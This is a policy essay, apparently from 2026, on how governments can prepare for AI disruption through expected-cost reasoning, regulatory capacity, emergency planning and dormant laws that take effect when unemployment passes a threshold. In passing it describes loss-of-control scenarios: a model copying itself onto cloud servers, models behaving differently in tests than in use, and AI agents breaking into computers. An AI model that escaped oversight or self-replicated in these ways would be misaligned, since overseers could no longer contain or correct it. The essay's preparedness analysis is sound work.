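| Pass a binding rule | 15 | 10 | 15 + 0.2 × 10 = 17 |

Preparing beats waiting when 2 + 40p is less than 100p, which is true above about 3%. The binding rule beats preparing when 15 + 10p is less than 2 + 40p, which is true above about 43%. Preparing is the best choice between those two probabilities, so people who disagree a lot about the risk could all support it.

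The range is wide because preparation costs only 2 in the example. If it cost 10, it would not be the best choice at any probability. The government should then wait if the probability is below about 17% and pass the rule if it is higher. So advocates of preparation need to show that it costs little and prevents much of the damage.

The example also assumes that a prepared government acts. Let q be the probability that it fails to act, in which case the full loss of 100 occurs. The expected cost of preparing is then 2 + p × (40 + 60q). At p = 20% this is 10 + 12q, so the binding rule is better than preparing once q exceeds about 58%. Once q exceeds about 83%, preparing is also worse than doing nothing.

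In the example, preparation therefore saves 60 if the government uses it and nothing otherwise, so halving the chance of use halves the expected benefit. The chance that it goes unused, q, is probably not small, judging by the bills that Congress didn't take up after the July break-in. One episode can't establish a frequency, but an estimate of q as low as 10% would need a reason to expect a different outcome next time.

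A high q favors the binding rule only if the government can pass it now. Often the opposition that would stop a prepared government from acting in a crisis is also strong enough to block the rule today. The choice is then between preparing and waiting, and preparing is better unless q is above 83%. People who work on preparation should probably spend as much effort on reducing q, for example by finding sponsors, as on improving the text.

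The 43% threshold comes from comparing expected losses, which treats a loss of 100 as exactly ten times as bad as a loss of 10. Someone who thinks it is much worse than that would switch to the binding rule at a lower probability.

### How much warning there would be

The example also assumes that the disruption arrives before an unprepared government can respond. If a clear warning came early enough to draft and pass the rule, the government could wait and pay the 15 only if warned. Its expected cost would be 0.2 × (15 + 10) = 5, half the cost of preparing. Preparation therefore matters most when building a response takes longer than the warning allows.

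Winter and Bullock assume that the institutions needed to govern very powerful AI will take years to build. This is easy to believe, given how long governments took to respond in the cases above. People disagree much more about how quickly AI might change.

The argument for expecting little warning is that AI may soon do most of the research that improves AI. This could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress happen in months or less. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think preliminary evidence suggests this is possible. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

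Better AI systems do better research, which produces better AI systems. Whether this loop speeds up depends on a number, r, which compares the growth of the AI research workforce with the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research, r stayed at that level and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

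If the president signed the SAFE AI Act on the day AI research became fully automated, the Act's 18-month delay would end just as the field reached ten times its present speed.

But several obstacles could slow or stop the acceleration. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and the evidence is mixed on whether a shortage would stop the acceleration. Good data may run short. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and a training run can take three months or more however skilled the researchers are. Chan and colleagues concede that they have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would matter.

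Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong the loop is now. They ask when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human researchers or computing power, and arrive at this condition:

return to research × research gain per point of capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

A point is one unit on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses many benchmarks to put AI models on a common scale. The first term is estimated at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the middle term must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. This means each extra point must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

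The best available figure is a gain of about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a Claude model from February 2025, and Anthropic engineers said in a survey that AI had made their work four times as productive. A 9% gain compounded over 16 points is roughly fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true average even further below the threshold. But the 9% is an average since early 2025, and they expect the current figure to be higher and rising. They also say they have almost no direct evidence on this term, so the calculation can't rule out an acceleration in the near future.

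Forecasts differ widely too. In a pilot study published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of the effective computing power behind AI would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. Clark was forecasting a different event, and the study came before much of the recent automation.

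The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect far more warning. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products, and getting people and companies to adopt them. Each stage has limits on how fast it can go, so they expect transformative effects to take decades, however quickly the methods improve. They describe this as the median outcome, not a certainty. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

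Evidence from ordinary businesses supports them so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

Adoption inside AI companies has been much faster. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. AI companies know the technology better than anyone and have a strong reason to use it, so hospitals and insurers will probably take longer. But an intelligence explosion wouldn't require them to adopt AI, at least at first.

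The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Chan and colleagues are mostly writing about invention, while Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest evidence is about adoption. AI could advance very quickly inside a few companies while most offices barely change, which is a fair description of 2026. The two sides mainly disagree about what would happen next. Narayanan and Kapoor reject a fast takeoff altogether, while Chan and colleagues think one could be dangerous but accept that experiments, supply chains and regulation might slow its effects on the rest of the world.

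The length of the warning therefore probably depends on the kind of disruption. Job losses require employers to adopt AI, which takes time. But a dangerous failure inside a laboratory requires no adoption, so the first warning may be the incident itself. This makes waiting easier to defend for labor policy than for rules on containing AI agents.

A government can decide whether to prepare without settling the dispute. In the invented example, p is 20%. If w is the probability that any disruption would come with enough warning to pass the rule in time, preparation is worth its cost as long as w is below about 83%. If a prepared government would fail to act half the time, that limit falls to about 67%. The binding rule beats waiting only if w is below 20%, so the case for it depends far more on disruption coming quickly. Someone who thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right could still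 reasonably pay for cheap preparation, but would have little reason to accept an expensive rule now.

Better information would give governments more warning, and there is surprising agreement on its value. Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to make reducing uncertainty a main goal. Chan and colleagues' first priority is to find out how far AI companies have automated their research, since the early signs of an acceleration would appear inside those companies. Even Rinehart, who would rather wait on new laws, writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". But detection helps only if a government has the staff and legal powers to respond.

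## Building the capacity to regulate before regulating

The most developed plan for building regulatory capacity early is *Radical Optionality*, the April 2026 essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
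2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and harms they will bring, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight sooner or later.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

They don't defend the first assumption, and a reader who gives it almost no chance of being true has little reason to support the rest. But the argument only requires that the assumption be possible, and Bullock allowed 15 years instead of ten when he restated the argument in July. The slow start of the 2022 cyber incident reporting law is consistent with the fourth assumption.

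### Against the market and against strict precaution

Winter and Bullock have some sympathy for people who would leave AI to the market, and they think regulators did real damage by overregulating nuclear power. But they suspect that the free-market position depends on an unstated doubt that AI will ever become very powerful. Hardly anyone wants a free market in nuclear weapons. If AI becomes comparably important to the military, governments will intervene whatever libertarians prefer, and an unprepared government is more likely to do it harshly or incompetently. The analogy is loose because, unlike a warhead, a general-purpose AI system has mostly harmless uses, but it still supports their modest conclusion that some regulation will be appropriate.

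Strict precaution would forbid any technology until its developers had proved it safe. Winter and Bullock object that this ignores the harm regulation can do. Some scholars argue that even a small chance of extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that restrictions in democracies might not reduce that chance, since authoritarian states would keep developing AI, and that advanced AI might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They ultimately rely on what they admit is a rough rule of thumb, that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. The rule is least useful for judging extinction risk, because the historical record cannot include a technology that wiped people out.

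They are equally doubtful about officials who try to predict a technology and write the rules in advance, because they think governments forecast badly and rules are hard to change afterwards. They also argue that an international ban on frontier AI was politically unrealistic in the near future, while California and New York had already passed transparency laws, so people who want stricter limits should support capacity building in the meantime.

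The "radical" part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is that governments would devote almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to these preparations. They write that even a 5% chance of some positive impact would justify a measure's cost "a thousand times over". For that to be true, a $100 million program would have to yield $2 trillion if it worked. It would need to yield only $2 billion to break even, which is much easier to believe. The same reasoning fails for political capital, since a president or committee chair can fight for only a few bills a year.

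### What each measure would let a government do

Winter and Bullock would have governments start by gathering information. Transparency rules require companies to publish information, while reporting rules require them to give it to an agency in confidence. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are mainly transparency laws. The Biden administration proposed a federal reporting rule, under which developers of the most advanced systems would have sent the Commerce Department their safety test results and details of their security. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. None of the companies objected to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. With such reports, an agency could compare what several companies know about their models and notice a dangerous trend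 that no single company would see. Audits would come next, so that the agency could check the reports.

Whistleblower protection would let officials hear about dangers that a company leaves out of its reports. Existing law mostly protects people who report lawbreaking, but a dangerous model may be legal. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos, since releasing a model with similar hacking abilities without warning would probably have been legal. SB 53 protects some reports of catastrophic risk, but only those made by employees whose job is to assess or manage it. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would also cover other people who tell an appropriate agency about a "substantial and specific" danger, much as federal law already protects railroad workers who report hazards.

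Information also has to reach the right people. Governments could assure AI companies that exchanging safety findings doesn't violate antitrust law, and set up secure channels between agencies and with allies. Through these channels, for example, British testers who found that a new model could attack power grids could warn the officials who protect American grids without first negotiating how to share the finding.

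If an agency could update the definitions in an existing rule, it could apply the rule to a new kind of model without a new law. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Earlier drafts of SB 1047 had a more flexible definition, and its sponsors probably added the fixed amount to reassure startups. Under a flexible definition, a company can't be sure that it will stay outside the rule. Flexibility also moves an important decision from elected legislators to agency officials.

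Government testing would let officials check a company's claims for themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on evaluations by the companies or by outside testers they choose. For the United States, Winter and Bullock propose first writing the Commerce Department's small testing center into law, with a larger budget and a broader mandate.

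Good security would make some regulation more useful, such as an order to delay a model's release. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run the model. A delay therefore won't keep the model from a foreign government that already has a copy. Winter and Bullock want detailed voluntary security standards, which the government could make a condition of federal grants and contracts, as the Pentagon does with its cybersecurity certification.

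Winter and Bullock consider hiring the most important measure. They think agencies should have more expertise on staff than today's rules require, so that they can assess a sudden threat without first recruiting someone who understands it. Governments can't match the pay at AI companies, so Winter and Bullock suggest faster hiring and a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts for emergencies. They also warn against blocking state AI laws before a federal replacement exists. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so a block would probably stay in place for years without a federal law to replace the state ones.

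Most of these measures would help a government know more, but none would give it a new power to halt a dangerous system. Winter and Bullock deliberately left out broader emergency powers.

### Planning for abilities instead of particular crises

Winter and Bullock chose their measures by judgment. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a systematic way to work out what a government needs. Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and harm, then prepare for those at the top. Pandemic flu topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. AI is even harder to predict, and the UK's national security risk assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away.

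Capability-based planning starts from what a government would need to be able to do. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud servers. Even if planners don't know how likely this is, they can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone could legally make the cloud company switch the servers off.

The method has four steps:

1. Build a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class, planners vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and look for scenarios to fit the eight combinations. This stops them from writing the same crisis over and over. In an older set of 15 US planning scenarios, 12 were about terrorism.
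2. List the government's possible capabilities as pairs of an action and a target, such as containing a deployed model. Mengesha and colleagues list 65.
3. Rate each capability against each scenario. Would it apply? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it? Raters then score its effectiveness and its side effects on three-point scales.
4. Choose a decision rule. One rule favors capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring, while another counts only those that are indispensable in the worst scenarios.

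The team tried this on 13 of the 65 capabilities, which it rated itself, at most twice each. It found that a government would need to prepare all but one of them in advance. Existing institutions could improvise part of the response to a biological or cyber threat, but much less of the response to a loss of control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so lacking any one of them could ruin the response. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every decision rule. Governments that disagree about the risks might therefore still agree to prepare these.

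Mengesha and colleagues call these results illustrative, which is fair for such a small trial. The result about coordination is also less informative than it looks, because almost any crisis goes better when officials work together. When the team counted only capabilities that would change the outcome, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32%, the highest figure. Still, a government can prepare to coordinate with little effort, by naming a lead agency for each type of crisis now and checking which officials already have working relationships with AI companies and allies.

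The method exposes a gap in *Radical Optionality*. A government that adopted all of Winter and Bullock's measures would know much more about a runaway model but might still lack the legal power to contain it. The method doesn't measure what any particular government can already do, or show when to invest.

### Emergency plans

People were writing about AI emergencies well before the Hugging Face break-in. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) borrowed ideas from counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where officials also prepare for threats without knowing their form or timing. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases (*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2025). The listing gives officials a reason to develop a working response, though it doesn't provide one.

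*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published by the US research organization RAND, examined cases where human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI system that acts on its own. It found no shared definition of such an incident, no agreement on the warning signs, and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. Detection depended mainly on developers, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Ordinary cybersecurity tools might also fail to contain a system that had already gained control of substantial resources. The paper recommended common detection criteria, regular drills at AI companies, and protected channels for employees to raise concerns. It also recommended that governments consider mandatory incident reporting.

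This holds up well a year later. OpenAI itself announced the July 2026 break-in, and a member of the European Parliament who had led work on the EU's AI Act complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post. After several more companies disclosed containment failures, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said voluntary reports had proved insufficient. Arnold called for mandatory reporting, the power to investigate serious incidents, and government response capabilities "in place before the next major incident".

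*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from CNAS, a Washington national security think tank, recommends that the US government draft contingency plans for several AI risks, run regular exercises with companies, and review each incident. It also recommends preparing a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements fail. RAND has already run similar exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" scenario in which participants acted as the president's senior national security advisers.

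A plan can still fail if nobody else knows about it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry where AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their planned responses to a set of scenarios. A public authority would check the plans for gaps and contradictions. Companies might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Comparing plans seems worth trying. The bonds would be much harder to administer, because somebody would have to decide in the middle of a crisis whether a company had broken its promise.

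Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 US specialists to assess 11 categories of legal measures over three rounds, and the group expressed limited optimism about them overall. The survey took place in early 2025, before SB 53 and the incidents of 2026, so the same people might answer differently now.

### What the US, UK and EU have now

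| Capacity | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Testing staff | A small center with no permanent leader | A 36-person unit |
| Information from developers | Duties under state laws, none under federal law | The AI Office can demand documents and access to models |
| Whistleblower protection | Limited protection for some staff under SB 53 | Covers reports of AI Act violations since August 2026 |
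| Power to restrict a model | Laws that Congress wrote for other purposes | The AI Office can have a model taken off the market |
| Updatable definitions | No federal AI law to update | Partly, but the law itself fixes the focus on models |

The EU has the strongest legal powers. On August 2, 2026, its AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and it has launched a whistleblower tool and appointed a lead scientific adviser. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit using these powers was tiny, and by October *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) was covering criticism of the pace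 and resourcing of enforcement. National governments are also behind. They had until August 2025 to tell the Commission about their single point of contact for enforcing the Act, but only eight member states had done so by March 2026, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

In the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discussed the risk that Europe would regulate without the expertise to enforce its rules. The staffing figure suggests they were right to worry. But a small team with legal powers can at least require answers, and it now has a concrete reason to ask for more staff.

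The UK has concentrated on hiring skilled people. Its AI Security Institute receives about ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, and two successive governments have measured the institute's success partly by whether it hires researchers from leading AI companies. In 2026 the UK also assessed all 23 of its national capabilities for responding to emergencies and, for the first time, had a team try to find their weaknesses. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the national risk register treats AI as a slow, chronic risk. That leaves the capabilities assessment as the only current way to plan for a sudden AI emergency, and no department is clearly responsible for that planning.

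The United States is home to most of the leading companies but has the weakest public institution of the three. In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to write the testing center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By November, the center had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and California will designate and oversee organizations that verify AI risks. These laws may supply some of the missing expertise, though Winter and Bullock doubt that most states can handle sensitive technical reports securely.

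### Does it suit the industry?

Jack Clark of Anthropic welcomed the essay in *Import AI 456*, where his heading described it as a "third way" between regulating and not regulating (Clark, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode with Bullock, *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, included a segment on whether the approach is too convenient for industry. The suspicion is reasonable, because Winter and Bullock select measures that would have a negligible effect on innovation, which excludes most of what companies would strongly oppose.

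Bullock openly says that capacity building should benefit the companies in the long run. If the public suddenly demands regulation, companies may prefer a government that can target its rules well. People who want strict limits can support these measures and keep campaigning. They probably need the capacity more than anyone, because an agency that licenses frontier models needs more expert testers than one that collects published safety plans. The three bills in Congress in December 2026 also combine a new regulator with the power to block dangerous models, so their sponsors evidently don't think they have to choose between capacity and strict limits.

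Winter and Bullock accept that preparation will stop being enough once transformative AI is imminent and serious risks are appearing. The weak point in their argument is that they give no test for when that has happened, which a reader who commented on Bullock's article called the harder problem. Without a test, a company can always say it's still too early for binding rules, even after its own AI agents have broken into someone else's computers.

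### Decay, capture and presidential control

Regulatory capacity declines without regular funding. Mengesha warns that without continuous investment, monitoring systems turn into periodic check-ins that give no early warning. Governments and companies also tend to underinvest in readiness because everyone benefits from it but only a few organizations bear the cost. In the United States, one change of president was enough to end the federal reporting rule, and the testing center has lost much of its public role even as interest in AI risk was rising. Establishing an agency and its budget by statute would help, although a president can still leave the top job empty.

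Capture is harder to prevent, and some of Winter and Bullock's ideas could make it worse. The people who best understand frontier models mostly work at the companies that build them. An agency that recruits from those companies, or calls on their staff as a reserve corps, will employ people who may hope to go back. Mengesha suggests an independent technical panel with rotating members to choose the scenarios and set the standards for auditing plans. Rules against working on a former employer's models would also help, but they would shrink an already small pool of experts.

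The stronger American objection is that the president controls the agencies. Winter and Bullock address a version of it, that officials given regulatory powers will look for reasons to use them. They answer that deliberately weak regulators are a poor safeguard, that reporting and testing powers are not easily abused, and that Congress and the White House should supervise the agencies. But White House supervision would not protect against abuse by the White House itself. Another reader of Bullock's article said that the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026 that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the testing center, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

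This seems a good reason to be careful about which powers an agency gets, but only a weak one for leaving it without experts. If a president suppresses a test result, someone could still leak it to Congress or the press, but without testers there would be no result to leak. Sending some reports to congressional committees as well as to the agency would make them harder to suppress.

### Emergency powers

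A power to halt a model or seize control of a company's servers is much easier to abuse than a power to read reports. For years, AI risk researchers recommended stronger emergency powers, because a runaway system or an AI-designed pathogen would require the executive to act fast. But Winter and Bullock chose not to recommend a radical expansion of laws such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense.

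Winter and Bullock's example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began after the company sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. To them, the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish a company for lawful positions in a contract negotiation. But they concede that in a real emergency, a government might need to exclude a company from defense supply chains or force it to change a model.

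Courts offer some protection, but it's slow and unpredictable. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one.

The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary an emergency power over AI. If Congress creates such a power, it can write in limits beforehand. The law could name the kinds of incident that justify an order, restrict the order to the model or servers involved, and give the company a quick hearing in court. It could also make each order expire after a few weeks unless Congress extends it. An expiry date on the whole law is a weaker limit than it seems, since Congress can remove it later, as it did for most of the Patriot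 Act's temporary powers. An expiry date on each order may work better because officials then have to justify every use.

Other safeguards would limit how governments use AI. Winter and Bullock favor letting officials use only systems that reliably refuse illegal orders. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes a general ban on certain government uses, with Congress passing an ordinary law to approve each exception. That would be a strong check on a president, but Congress passes so few laws that it might also block useful systems.

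### Regulatory debt

Governments that lack suitable powers over a new technology tend to stretch laws written for other industries to cover it. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) say this builds up regulatory debt, which they compare to technical debt, the programmer Ward Cunningham's term for shortcuts that get software out quickly but make every later change harder. They argue that the problem began well before AI, because Congress never properly regulated data brokers, cloud computing, search engines or app stores, all of which AI companies now depend on.

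Ramzanali and Lenhart give an example from June 2026. Citing national security, the Commerce Department used export rules to make Anthropic cut off access to its latest models, while the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to restrict an upcoming release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. The government published no standard that other developers could use to judge when they would face the same treatment.

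Some debt is reasonable, as Cunningham himself thought. Existing law let California sue OpenAI before Congress had passed anything. Debt becomes a problem if a workable shortcut removes the pressure to write a proper law.

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency with authority over safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. They doubt that an industry body could replace it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed one modeled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised the idea. But FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed and answers to a government regulator. Similarly, Winter and Bullock support private regulation as long as a competent public office supervises it.

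The diagnosis is more convincing than the remedy. Congress couldn't pass a narrow AI safety bill in September, and an agency with authority over half the technology industry would have many more opponents. The events of June also expose a problem for *Radical Optionality*. The paper left new emergency powers off its list to avoid abuse, but within two months the administration had used an export law to restrict a company's models anyway. A narrow power with a published standard and a right of appeal might have been less dangerous than the improvised one.

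## Laws passed in advance that take effect on a trigger

A dormant law lets a legislature decide before a crisis how the government will respond. Once the trigger is met, the law takes effect without another vote, so the government is less likely to fail to act. But legislators have to set the trigger's numerical threshold years before they know what they will need it for.

Such a law has five parts: a measure, a threshold, an official who certifies the result, a response, and a rule for ending it. The U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), a bill from Senator Ron Wyden that Congress has not passed, has all five:

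1. The measure is the average unemployment rate over the latest three months of published data.
2. The threshold is 5.5%, in one state or in the whole country. A separate trigger fires if the national average rises at least half a point above its lowest level of the previous 12 months.
3. The Secretary of Labor certifies the rates. Every monthly jobs report would have to state whether the half-point trigger had fired.
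4. The response is extra weeks of unemployment benefits, 13 at first and rising in steps to 52, which the federal government would pay for in full.
5. The 5.5% triggers switch off when the average falls below 5.5%. The half-point trigger switches off only after the average has fallen for two months in a row, is below 5.5%, and is less than 1.5 points above where it stood when the trigger fired.

Small differences in a trigger's wording matter. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics never collected the data for an October unemployment rate. A law that required figures for three consecutive months would have been missing one, but Wyden's bill uses the latest three available. It also matters who certifies that the trigger has been met. In August 2025, President Trump fired the bureau's head after a weak jobs report. If billions of dollars depended on the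 monthly figure, presidents would have one more reason to pressure the people who produce it.

### Proposals for mass job loss

The most detailed company plan is the Economic Policy Framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. It sorts responses into three tiers and uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger:

| Tier | Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for companies that retain staff |
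| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for hard-hit industries, payments to people who have used up their benefits or can't find a first job |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income replacement, new taxes, possibly a basic income or a national wealth fund |

Tier 1 doesn't need a trigger, because Anthropic wants the government to start on it now. The investment accounts, for example, would do little for someone who loses a job soon, but their returns compound, so starting earlier makes them worth more. In Tier 2, Anthropic would also support regulation to slow the pace at which employers replace workers, as long as it applied to every firm. This support is notable because Anthropic sells the technology, though the regulation would cost the company nothing until unemployment had more than doubled.

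An unemployment rate of 10% would be a late trigger. US unemployment peaked at 10.0% in October 2009, four months after the Great Recession officially ended, so a law with that trigger would have stayed dormant through nearly all of the worst downturn in decades. "Historical peaks" is too vague to serve as a trigger, since it could mean the 14.8% of April 2020 or the roughly 25% of 1933. Anthropic describes scenarios rather than statutory thresholds, however, and it also wants governments to watch wages and labor force participation.

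OpenAI's version, from April 2026, is much shorter. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes first ensuring that existing programs work at scale, then defining cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption from AI passes "defined thresholds", but it doesn't propose any thresholds. The company called its ideas "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) and had received more than 400 responses by June. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* judged many of the ideas politically implausible unless severe disruption scrambled the parties' coalitions, which is roughly the situation that pre-positioning is meant for. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported doubts about how far to trust the company's motives. Omitting the thresholds doesn't ease those doubts, because the numbers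 are what people disagree about, and anyone can support a proposal that leaves them out.

Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman and co-author of the state's RAISE Act, made a triggered payment part of his campaign for Congress. In Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026), he compared it to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down. In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores says the triggers would be sustained falls in labor force participation, squeezed wages in affected industries, or rapid productivity growth without matching job growth. The money would go to direct payments, retraining and AI oversight. It would come partly from a tax on tokens, the small units of text in which companies measure AI use, and partly from warrants, which would let the government buy shares in AI companies at a high fixed price. Warrants pay off only if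 the companies become enormously valuable, so that part of the funding has its own trigger and doesn't need an official to certify that it has been met, though a company can become valuable without putting many people out of work.

Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23, which left the plan without its author in Congress. With 85% of the vote counted, he had 35% to Micah Lasher's 39%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Political groups with money from the AI industry had spent heavily against him. His narrow loss in a crowded field is poor evidence of what voters thought of the dividend.

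The token tax resurfaced within weeks in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced on August 6 and which went to committee. The tax would apply whatever happened to jobs, and only the increases in its rates would depend on unemployment. A company would initially owe 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever was larger. Taking the larger amount makes it harder for a company to avoid the tax by relabeling what it sells. According to PRIA's summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. Mass unemployment might well count as one, so the clause could cut off the job program's funding when the program needed it.

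Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) described a broader bill that Senator Brian Schatz was planning. If unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters, regulators and federal grant and loan programs would have to prioritize jobs in their decisions.

Most other proposals in Congress have no trigger. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) lists several, including Bernie Sanders's one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to give the public shares in them, and a bipartisan tax credit of up to $2,500 a year per employee for AI training. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills on AI and work in the year to March 2026, which dealt mainly with collecting data and supporting training.

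Governor Gavin Newsom's order of May 21, 2026 also starts with data collection. It told California's agencies to identify early warning signs of job disruption, build a dashboard, and recommend within 180 days how to update the state's layoff notice law (Office of Governor Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses*, 2026). It also told them to study severance standards and "universal basic capital", which would give residents a stake in the economy's assets. The Office of Governor Newsom (2026) launched the dashboard a month later.

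California now has a way to measure disruption, but it has not set a threshold or a response. Rosenquist, MacDonald and colleagues, in *California Executive Order Focuses on Worker Protections for Disruption Caused by AI*, expect the studies to support later laws. But Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor can drop the project.

### The case for ordinary unemployment insurance

Some labor economists think AI-specific schemes are a distraction. In *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, published in The Argument, Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab argues that nobody knows which workers AI will displace. About ten years ago, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but radiology jobs have since become more popular than ever. A subsidy for radiologists would have helped the wrong people. Unemployment insurance exists in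 all 50 states and pays workers whatever the cause of their layoff.

This argument is stronger than it may first appear, because regular unemployment insurance is already triggered for each person by losing a job. A graphic designer who is laid off when national unemployment is 4% can claim benefits immediately. National and state unemployment rates affect only how long the payments last.

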